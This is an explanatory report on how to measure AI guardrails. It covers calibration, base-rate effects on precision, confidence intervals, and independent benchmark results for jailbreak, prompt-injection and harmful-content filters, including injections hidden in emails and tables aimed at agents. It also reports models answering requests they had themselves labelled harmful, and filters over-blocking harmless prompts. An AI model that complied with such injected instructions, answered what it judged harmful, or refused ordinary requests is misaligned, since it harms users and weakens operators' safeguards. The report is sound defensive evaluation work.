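A guardrail is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the items it scores near 0.8 are harmful. A guardrail can rank items correctly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, squaring well-calibrated scores would keep the items in the same order, but the scores would no longer match the probability of harm. Calibration matters most when an operator uses the score for more than a yes-or-no decision, for instance by sending everything between 0.4 and 0.7 to a human reviewer.

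Expected calibration error measures this by grouping items by confidence, finding the gap between confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and averaging those gaps. Lek and colleagues report 0.0875 for their model and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, or average gaps of about 9 and 14 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome, which is 1 for harmful items and 0 for harmless ones. An item scored at 0.9 therefore adds 0.01 if it is harmful and 0.81 if it is harmless.

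Good calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to live traffic with a different share of harmful items. If half the test items are harmful, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is harmful. In traffic that is 1% harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8% probability of harm.

### Why precision collapses when harm is rare

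The same thing happens to precision, and the calculation needs only three numbers. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* prompts, *bN* are harmful and the guardrail catches *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it wrongly blocks *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Precision is the caught harmful prompts divided by everything blocked:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

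In Palit and Woods's test, Lakera Guard had a recall of 0.501 and a false-positive rate of 0.057. On their test set, which was 75.8% harmful, the formula gives a precision of about 0.96. A buyer might take this to mean that the product is almost always right when it blocks something.

Now suppose that it screens 100,000 prompts of which 1% are harmful. It catches 501 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 5,643 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Precision is 501 / 6,144, or about 8%, so more than nine out of ten blocked users did nothing wrong. The table shows how it changes with the base rate:

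| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 75.8% | 96% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The product would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, less than a tenth of what the test found, for half of its blocks to be right at a base rate of 1%. As a rule of thumb, when harm is rare, the false-positive rate must be no higher than about recall multiplied by the base rate for at least half of blocks to be right. This assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in live traffic, but they may change because real attackers and customers write differently from testers.

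Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what a block does. If a block ends the conversation, 8% is very poor. If it only sends the prompt to a slower and better check, the operator has narrowed 100,000 prompts down to 6,144, of which 8% are harmful instead of 1%. A second check with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on these prompts would catch about 451 of the 501 harmful ones and wrongly block about 282 harmless ones. Precision would rise to about 62%, but the 499 harmful prompts that the first check missed would still get through.

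Accuracy also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. In this test set the share was 75.8%, so a filter that blocked every prompt would be 75.8% accurate. Lakera Guard's accuracy was 60.8%, and no dedicated security tool was more accurate than blocking everything. In traffic that is 1% harmful, Lakera Guard would be about 93.9% accurate with the same recall and false-positive rate, while blocking everything would be 1% accurate.

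### Estimating the true rate of harm from the flagged rate

An operator usually doesn't know the base rate. The share of traffic that the guardrail flags is only a rough estimate, because it includes false alarms as well as real harm. An LLM judge's count of failures has the same problem.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for this kind of problem. It rearranges the formula given earlier for a judge's measured failure rate, so as to find the true rate:

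true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The judge in the earlier example, with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 12%, reported failure rates of 15.4% and 13.7%. The corrected rates are (15.4 − 12) / (98 − 12), or about 4%, and (13.7 − 12) / (98 − 12), or about 2%. These match the true rates, so the company can now see that failures fell by half.

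For the guardrail that flags 6.144% of traffic, the formula gives a harmful share of (6.144 − 5.7) / (50.1 − 5.7), or 1%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the real rate were 5.0% instead of 5.7%, the same flagged rate would imply that 2.5% of traffic was harmful. At 6.5%, the formula would give a negative share, which is impossible. Because the 5.7% comes from about 121 harmless prompts, the 1% estimate has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, and running the guardrail on another million prompts of traffic would barely reduce it.

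Having people label more items reduces the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty in the flagged rate. In one of their examples, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and it marks 30% of a test set as correct. Even with an unlimited test set, it takes about 200 human-labelled answers to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then deciding how to divide the remaining labelling. When harm is rare, most of the labelling should go to harmless items, because the false-positive rate causes nearly all the uncertainty.

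The correction can also fail if the judge's error rates were measured on a different model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one judge's recall for correct answers exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.38 for one model but by only 0.09 for the other. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies every error. When error rates from one model were used to correct both models' biology scores, the result ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting the gap separately for each model.

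A company that compares its product with the guardrail off and on could make the same mistake. The harmful replies that get past the guardrail may be the best disguised, so the judge may miss a larger share of them. Human reviewers should therefore label a sample of replies from both runs.

### How much could be luck

Any measured rate comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would include the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest version takes the measured rate *p* from *n* items and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It works badly when *p* is close to 0 or 1, which is where most guardrail claims are. The Wilson interval is more reliable there:

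(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the rate the tester would get after adding about two successes and two failures to the data, which pulls extreme results towards 50%. For the false-positive rate above, about 7 blocked prompts out of 121, the simple method gives a range of 1.6% to 9.9% and the Wilson interval gives 2.8% to 11.5%. With recall held at 50.1% and a base rate of 1%, the Wilson range implies a precision of about 4% to 15%. Recall is better measured, because the set has 379 harmful prompts, but its interval still runs from 45% to 55%.

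Zero failures need particular care. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher bound, about 3.8/*n*, because it is two-sided.)

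One tool in the same comparison, LangKit's Canary Scanner, wrongly blocked none of the 121 harmless prompts. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its false-positive rate at 2.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly block nearly 2,500 of 99,000 harmless prompts. On a public set with 399 harmless prompts, the scanner blocked one. A company would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

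When two guardrails are tested on the same prompts, their confidence intervals can overlap even if one is clearly better. Suppose one catches 300 of 400 harmful prompts and the other catches 320. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference is 5 percentage points, give or take 5.8, which could be luck. But if the better guardrail caught 30 prompts that the weaker one missed, and the weaker one caught 10 that the better one missed, the margin of error shrinks to about 3.1 points. The guardrails agreed on the other 360 prompts, so those don't contribute to the difference.

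### Repeated runs are not new evidence

These intervals assume that the items are independent, but in guardrail tests they often aren't. A tester may produce dozens of variants of one attack, or run each scenario several times because models give different answers on different runs. If a guardrail catches a scenario on the first run, it will probably catch it on later runs.

A standard adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 50 scenarios run 10 times each and ρ = 0.5, the 500 trials count as about 91 independent ones. If every run of a scenario gave the same result, the 500 trials would count as only 50. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 6%, but a company that treated all 500 trials as independent would claim 0.6%.

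The right interval also depends on what the company wants to claim. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For a guardrail, "it stopped these 50 attacks" is a claim about benchmark accuracy, while "it stops attacks like these" is a claim about generalized accuracy, which is what customers care about. Extra runs make each scenario's result more precise, but they can't replace new scenarios.

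NIST recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates how hard each question is and separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. In an analysis of 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. The models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one using word problems about tables and the other asking whether arguments were valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task, but their success varied more between questions. Similarly, a guardrail may respond consistently to each attack but always fail on the same few, and an attacker who finds one of those can use it every time.

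Some researchers already analyse their tests this way. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) runs the same prompts under different settings, and its statistical models give each prompt its own baseline so that repeated answers to a prompt don't count as independent evidence.

Testers can work out beforehand whether a test is large enough by calculating its statistical power, the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 3%, a company needs about 1,500 independent prompts in each of two separate groups. A test with 100 in each would usually miss that fall. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends this kind of power analysis when choosing a benchmark.

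This guidance only partly covers guardrail claims, because the Network's document excludes the testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results. NIST's broader draft advice, AI 800-2, includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, says that it covers automated benchmarks of language models and agent systems and that its practices are voluntary. The statistics also apply to guardrails, but a vendor that publishes only a percentage breaks no rule in these documents.

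### Relative and absolute reductions

Companies often express a guardrail's benefit as a percentage reduction. ProtectAI's LLM Guard, another product in the Palit and Woods comparison, let through 31% of the hand-written attacks when it was given only the user's prompt, and 5% when it was also given the application's instructions. That is an absolute reduction of 26 percentage points and a relative reduction of 26 / 31, or about 84%.

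As with DoorDash's 90%, the relative figure means little without the starting rate. A fall from 0.31% to 0.05% would also be an 84% cut, but it would stop 26 more attacks in every 10,000 instead of about 2,600.

A vendor could accurately advertise "84% fewer successful attacks", but the claim would also leave out the results that got worse. With the added instructions, LLM Guard let through 56% of one group of automatically generated attacks, up from 46%. Over the whole test set, its recall fell from 60% to 56%. Its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 36%.

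## Public benchmarks for guardrails and what independent tests have found

Anyone can run a published test set, so outsiders can check the results a company reports on it and compare products that companies never tested side by side. But many of these sets are small, and each reflects its creators' idea of what counts as harmful.

### What the main test sets contain

| Test set | Contents | Share harmful | Labelled by | Main gaps |
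|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 prompts written by people | 31% | People | No model replies |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 real prompts to a public chatbot | 7% | People | Only about 360 harmful prompts |
| BeaverTails | 11,088 single exchanges | 55% | People | No longer conversations |
| HarmBench | 320 instructions written by people | 100% | Nobody (harmful by design) | No harmless prompts |
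| WildGuardTest | About 1,700 prompts with replies, some synthetic | Mixed | People | No longer conversations |
| XSTest | 450 prompts written by people | 44% | People | Small; no model replies |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, plus 600 harmful ones | Under 1% | Language models | Very few harmful prompts |

The descriptions of five of these sets come from *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024). The description of WildGuardTest comes from *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with Nvidia.

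XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-blocking. XSTest has 250 safe prompts containing words common in dangerous requests, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. A filter's result on these prompts shows whether it reacts to words instead of meaning, but not how often it would block ordinary customers. The hard chemistry questions in Anthropic's tests have the same limitation.

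HarmBench, XSTest and OR-Bench were designed to test whole models by checking whether they answer or refuse. (HarmBench is also the source of one of the LLM judges discussed earlier.) OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest suit filters better, because each text has a label to compare with the filter's verdict. BeaverTails was made for training safer models, but its labelled replies can also test an output filter.

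Testers often take prompts designed to test language models, run them through a filter, and report the share it blocks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) warns against doing this with attacks that software generated by searching for text that defeats one particular model, because the filter's score then depends partly on which model the attacker targeted. The objection is weaker for HarmBench's plain instructions, which contain no attack. The bigger problem with those is that a filter could score 100% by blocking everything.

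### How GuardBench and AILuminate work

GuardBench combines 40 datasets into one test for guard models. Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considered more than 100 existing datasets and kept 35. They left out posts from social networks, datasets labelled by automated tools, and jailbreaks. They added five datasets of their own. Four are machine translations of about 31,000 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and the fifth has 22,180 replies to harmful requests. An uncensored model wrote those replies under instructions to be safe or unsafe, and the instruction determined the label. The researchers checked a sample by hand.

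The 40 sets use different lists of harms, and Bassani and Sanchez found no generally accepted list to map them to, so they reduced every label to "safe" or "unsafe". This makes the sets easy to combine, but the scores don't show which kinds of harm a model misses, such as hate speech or weapons requests. In their comparison of 13 models, a general model with no special training did about as well as guard models of similar size.

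The public leaderboard uses F1. Bassani and Sanchez rejected the area under the precision-recall curve because they found that it gave too much weight to precision and hid weak recall. But F1 gives high scores to over-blocking when most items in a set are harmful, as it did in Palit and Woods's test, and 19 of the 40 sets contain only unsafe items. Based on the shares of unsafe items in Bassani and Sanchez's paper, a filter that blocked everything would average about 79% over all 40. IBM's own Granite Guardian scored 86% when IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that it led the leaderboard. If the leaderboard takes a simple average, the top model was only about seven points ahead of a filter that blocked everything.

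AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whole chat systems. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of evaluator models is used to identify replies that break the rules. A system gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades are based on comparing its rate of bad replies with a reference system's, so "good" means roughly as safe as the reference. In October 2025, MLCommons released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack. A guardrail can raise a system's grade, but a buyer would need grades with and without the guardrail to know how much it contributed.

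These benchmarks also differ in how much of their data is public. MLCommons hides half of AILuminate's prompts. Bassani's GuardBench is fully public and includes scripts that reproduce its results, so anyone can check them, but guardrail makers can also train on the items. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris publishes examples from its BELLS benchmark but keeps the full set private. Researchers must request access to its successor, BELLS-O.

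### BELLS: products that missed plain requests

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised products with general models that they simply asked to label each prompt as harmful or benign. They collected 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, and rewrote them as more than 5,000 jailbreaks. These are some of the results, from tests in January and February 2025:

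| System | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful prompts caught | Plain harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

(The paper's main table appears to swap the headings of the two detection columns. The order here follows CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, and the paper's own results by type of harm agree with it.)

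LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost no plain requests for help with the same harms. It also flagged 80% of harmless requests written as jailbreaks, so it was responding to the style of a jailbreak, whatever the request inside. GPT-4 was better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. When both were written as jailbreaks, its detection rate was 54 percentage points higher for the harmful ones, compared with only seven points higher for NeMo.

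Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the product is for. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard focus on jailbreaks, but defend testing them on plain requests because a real misuse filter has to handle both. That is a good reason not to use either product alone, but weaker evidence that specialised products in general can't recognise harm.

Meta's Llama Guard 4, a content moderator, is a fairer comparison. Averaged across the paper's results for each type of harm, it caught about 63% of the plain harmful prompts, against about 85% for GPT-4. However, it scored highest of all the moderators and general models on improper expert advice, at 46.7%, while no general model scored above 30%. Many people wouldn't call a request for medical or legal advice harmful, so a low score in this category may only mean that a model defines harm differently. The paper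 gives no false-positive rate for Llama Guard 4.

GPT-4 also had some advantage, because the researchers used it to label the prompts before people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones. The test doesn't cleanly separate specialised systems from general ones, because the version of NeMo it included used GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt.

The overall BELLS score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms and a quarter to each detection rate:

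score = ¼ × (jailbreak recall) + ¼ × (plain recall) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A filter that blocks everything or nothing scores 0.5, so LLM Guard's 0.70 is only 0.20 better than a useless filter. The false-positive rate used to calculate the score also leaves out harmless requests written as jailbreaks, which LLM Guard usually blocked.

The researchers also found that general models often answered requests that the models themselves had labelled harmful when asked to classify them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had labelled harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This suggests that a separate check can help even if it uses the same model as the chatbot.

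### BELLS-O: specialised filters catch up on content

A year later, Waibl and colleagues got quite different results when they tested 28 systems from 17 providers for BELLS-O, which they presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. On content moderation, the best specialised filters caught about 95% of harmful items and the best general models about 94%, both with few false alarms. The summary describes the filters as 5–10 times faster than the general models and about 10 times cheaper.

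A revised version of the paper covers 33 systems and repeats most of the content tests five times. These are some of its results for prompts, from a set of 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless ones:

| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
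| WildGuard | Specialised | 92.5% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

In the paper's paired test, the difference between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b was small enough to be due to chance. The spread among specialised systems, and among general ones, is much larger than the gap between the best of each, so a system's type is a poor guide to what to buy.

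Qwen3Guard's lead also depends on how its labels are counted. It labels prompts as safe, unsafe or "controversial", and Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have caught 82.3% of harmful prompts and ranked in the bottom half. Counting it as harmful caused no false alarms, but this test set leaves out borderline prompts, where an operator would expect most false alarms.

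The cost advantage is less clear than the speed advantage. Running all 1,400 prompts one at a time cost $0.18 with Qwen3Guard, $0.69 with GPT-5.2 and $0.09 with gpt-oss-120b. Processing them in batches cut Qwen3Guard's cost to $0.006. An operator could get that price when checking old conversations overnight, but not when screening a few live chats at a time.

For jailbreaks, the workshop paper reports that general models were ahead, because every specialised system with high recall also blocked too many harmless prompts. That paper averaged results for jailbreaks and prompt injections, however. The revised version separates them, and specialised products look much better on prompt injections:

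| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts blocked (jailbreak sets) | Prompt injections caught | Harmless prompts blocked (injection sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| PIGuard (specialised) | 73% | 59% | 92% | Under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (specialised) | 52% | 31% | 58% | Under 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | 86% | 13% | 53% | 2% |

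PIGuard caught 92% of prompt injections with almost no false alarms, while the best general model caught 69%. But both sets of injections are public, so some developers may have trained their models on them. In the jailbreak tests, many of the "harmless" prompts are innocent requests worded like attacks. An operator that wants to stop every attempt to manipulate its chatbot might be happy to block them, which would make Lakera Guard's 82% false-alarm rate less worrying.

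Newer general models did not always detect more misuse. GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.2, though it also raised fewer false alarms. This counts against the 2025 paper's main claim that a model's general ability largely determines how well it detects misuse.

### Products, data or selection?

Strong specialised filters for harmful content already existed when Mariaccia and colleagues ran their tests, which is evidence that better products don't explain the change between the two studies. WildGuard came out in 2024, before the first study, and caught 92.5% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O. The best newer filter caught only 2.4 percentage points more.

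The 2025 study deliberately covered only products that GuardBench had not, which ruled out the first Llama Guard models and several other content moderators. The 2026 study includes many more moderators, but it tests LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, the two products that did worst on plain harmful prompts in 2025, only on jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their absence from the 2026 content ranking probably accounts for most of the apparent improvement.

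The test data changed too. Llama Guard 4 caught about 63% of plain harmful prompts in the first study and 70.4% in the second. Since the model has the same name and size in both, different prompts or settings probably explain the rise. The second study drops the categories for expert advice and government decisions and keeps only clearly harmful or harmless prompts, which makes its content test easier. Lakera Guard's recall rose from 66.5% to 89.6%, but its false-positive rate doubled, so it may just be blocking more readily. Running the old and new products on both datasets would separate the effects of product changes from those of data changes.

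Waibl and colleagues also found a problem in their own data. In their first run, one of Mistral's models scored about 97%, well above its scores on other benchmarks. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, and the researchers concluded that the tested model was picking up patterns in the related model's writing. When they had another model paraphrase 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. If the paraphrased prompts account for the whole fall, recall on them dropped by about nine points.

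### Is recall the critical measure?

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, compares 14 open guard models on 79,331 samples. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen's guard model had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of unsafe content, while some larger models missed up to 75%. The paper calls recall "the critical metric" because missing harmful content is riskier than blocking harmless content.

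That is true for some products, but it depends on how much worse a miss is and how rare harm is. Suppose guardrail A catches 84% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones, while guardrail B catches 70% and wrongly blocks 1% (invented numbers). In 100,000 prompts of which 1% are harmful, A catches 140 more harmful prompts and blocks 8,910 more harmless ones. A is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 64 times as much as a wrongful block. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, A is better if:

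cost of a miss / cost of a wrongful block > (1 − *b*)(*f*_A − *f*_B) / (*b*(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If 10% of prompts were harmful, the ratio would need to be only about 6. Artificial Analysis recommends prioritizing recall for clinical tools and child safety, and fewer false alarms for social platforms and creative tools.

The 14-model comparison draws its 79,331 samples from HarmBench, StrongREJECT, BeaverTails and RealToxicityPrompts, which also limits what its recall figures show. GuardBench lists 320 items from HarmBench and 213 from StrongREJECT, all harmful. If the comparison used the same numbers, more than 99% of its samples would come from BeaverTails and RealToxicityPrompts. GuardBench excludes RealToxicityPrompts because an automated tool labelled it, so recall on that dataset partly measures agreement with another classifier. The comparison's abstract gives no false-positive rates,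 and without them readers can't tell whether the top-scoring model recognises harm better or just blocks more.

Other comparisons show that guard models differ widely in this respect. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 of them on the prompts, reasoning and final answers of models that reason before replying. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision and often flagged safe content, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 had the opposite pattern. A buyer who looked only at recall would pick from the first group without seeing how often those models flag safe content.

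Recall alone may not show whether a guard model does better than random guessing. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measures recall on items that break rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Llama Guard 3 1B scored between 46% and 56% in all 16 categories, about what random guessing would give. A tester would need the model's results on harmless items to rule out guessing.

### Groundedness

Tests of groundedness are separate from tests of harmful content, because an answer can be harmless but unsupported by its source. RAGTruth, a public dataset from 2024, contains nearly 18,000 replies that language models wrote from source documents. People marked the unsupported words in each reply, so the dataset can test whether a groundedness check finds the right sentence as well as whether it flags the right reply. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, tests language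 models rather than groundedness checks. It has 1,719 tasks, about half of them hidden, and LLM judges decide whether each answer stays within the document provided.

Comparisons of groundedness products are harder to find. GuardBench's 40 datasets include none on hallucination. The AI Guardrails Index, which compared 24 systems in 2025, has a hallucination category. However, its publisher, Guardrails AI, sells guardrails and appears at the top of most categories. A buyer who reads that a groundedness check removes 75% of hallucinations will struggle to find an independent figure for a competing product.

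### Agents

Agents have even less coverage. BELLS and BELLS-O test single prompts or replies and leave out agents that use tools. One exception comes from Mozilla.ai, which tested open guardrails on agent tasks in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. It used attacks hidden in emails and tables from BIPIA, a public benchmark, together with 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset. These are some of the results:

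| Detector | Precision, emails | Recall, emails | Precision, tables | Recall, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 79% | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| Sentinel | 93% | 82% | 35% | 2% |
| Deepset | 64% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 70% | 58% | 25% | 4% |

Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables, so a guardrail's success on one kind of document is a poor guide to its success on another. PIGuard caught about 10,800 attacks in the email set, and its precision of 79% means it also flagged roughly 2,900 harmless prompts, about a quarter of them. Its precision was higher on tables only because that set has twice as many attacks and the same harmless prompts. These figures conflict with Mozilla.ai's conclusion that PIGuard did well on both sets and still let harmless prompts through.

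In BELLS-O, PIGuard's false-positive rate was under 1% on the prompt-injection sets and 59% on the jailbreak sets, so the rate depends heavily on which harmless items the tester chooses. Mozilla.ai's test has no harmless emails or tables. A detector could therefore score well by recognising that a text is an email, and the results don't show how often PIGuard would block an ordinary one.

Mozilla.ai also tested two judge models on 13,054 examples of an agent calling software functions. The task was to judge whether the agent had picked a suitable function and supplied the right information. GLIDER had an F1 of 0.38 and FlowJudge 0.09. FlowJudge improved to 0.5 when its prompt included three worked examples, but its verdicts often changed between repeated runs on the same data, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.26. Neither model was designed for this job, so the results mainly show that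 a general-purpose judge can't be relied on to check an agent's actions without adaptation.

### Is there an industry baseline?

In 2024, the first paper on *BELLS* reported that there was no widely recognised method for evaluating these safeguards. Artificial Analysis has since made the same point about guard models, even though several benchmarks now exist. GuardBench comes closest to a common standard, because its software runs every model on the same 40 datasets. But it doesn't cover jailbreaks, groundedness or agents, and its non-English prompts are machine translations. Native speakers rated the translations above four out of five on average, but checked only about 100 prompts per language.

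A larger obstacle is that products are designed to detect different things. In BELLS-O, Microsoft's content filter caught 93% of sexual content and 90% of hate speech but only 7% of prompts about hacking and malware, so its average of 52.9% is a poor guide to its performance in any of these categories. Poly-Guard, also published as *PolyGuard*, tests 19 guard models across eight fields, including finance and law, and many of the models' results vary widely from one type of risk to another. On its data protection rules, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had a recall of 0.5%, compared with 6% for Llama Guard 4 and 64% for Llama Guard 2.

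A company can still compare its product with a specific published result, such as the 89.5% median recall of the 24 systems in BELLS-O's prompt test. But a bank whose filter catches 92% of requests for investment advice that its policy forbids has not beaten that median, because none of the 24 systems had to apply the bank's policy.

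## Why the same product scores differently, and how to compare products fairly

Two careful testers can get very different scores for the same guardrail if they send it different text, set it up differently, or use different rules to turn its output into a verdict. Palit and Woods's comparison of LLM security tools illustrates this well, because they ran most of the tools three times and changed what the tools had to read.

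### Seven tools, three runs

Palit and Woods found 13 tools. They tested all four open-source ones but only three of the nine proprietary ones (Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Azure Prompt Shield). Their list of limitations gives the number of proprietary tools tested as four, but they report results for three. Most of the makers of the other proprietary tools offered no trial or did not respond.

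The 500 test prompts targeted four applications: an English-to-French translator, a personal finance chatbot with access to bank details, a tool that turns questions into database commands and runs them, and a general chatbot. Palit and Woods wrote some of the 379 attacks by hand and generated the rest with three attack programs. They made 30 of the 121 harmless prompts look like attacks, so the false-positive rates come partly from unusually difficult prompts.

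In the first run, each tool received only the user's prompt. In the second, Palit and Woods added the application's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) before the user's prompt.

| Tool | Recall, prompt alone | Recall, with system prompt | False positives, prompt alone | False positives, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 70.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
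| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 48.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| LangKit Similarity Scanner | 21.8% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 9.9% |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 4.1% |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 56.2% | 12.3% | 36.3% |

Rebuff, the remaining open-source tool, caught 84% of attacks in the first run but also blocked 68% of harmless prompts. In the second run it took three to five minutes per prompt and timed out, so it has no score.

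Lakera Guard had lower recall than LLM Guard and Vigil in the first run and higher recall than both in the second. With the system prompt, it caught about 79 more attacks and wrongly blocked about 10 more harmless prompts. It may have become better at telling attacks from harmless prompts, or the longer text may only have pushed more of its scores over the threshold. Azure Prompt Shield's improvement is easier to interpret, because it caught about 44 more attacks and wrongly blocked only one more harmless prompt.

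The system prompt can help a guardrail judge a request. Asking for every customer's balance, for example, might be routine for an internal database tool but an attack on a translator. But pasting the system prompt in front of the user's text is a crude way to supply that context. A detector that looks for instructions hidden in user text may flag the operator's instructions, which might be why LLM Guard's false-positive rate tripled.

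One of the paper's findings can't be right as printed. Palit and Woods report that GPT-3.5-Turbo, their general baseline model, missed every hand-written attack once it had the system prompt, and they use this to argue for add-on tools. But they also report 98.9% recall for that run, which means the model missed only about four of all 379 attacks. Their percentages for the hand-written group are consistent with 81 attacks in that group alone.

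### Better detection or a different mix?

For the third run, Palit and Woods used a public set of 263 malicious and 399 harmless prompts from the company Deepset. Every security tool was more accurate on it than in the first run. Palit and Woods suggest that the attacks are simpler and that some makers may have trained their tools on them.

That fits Lakera Guard, whose recall rose to 70.7% while its false-positive rate fell to 0.7%, but not LLM Guard, whose accuracy rose from 67% to 76% although its recall fell from 60% to 41%. LLM Guard is much better at passing harmless prompts than at catching attacks, and the Deepset set is 60% harmless, so with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the first run, it would have been about 77% accurate on Deepset's mix of prompts. Vigil's recall also fell, from 52% to 45%, while its accuracy rose by 16 percentage points.

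### One guard model in four papers

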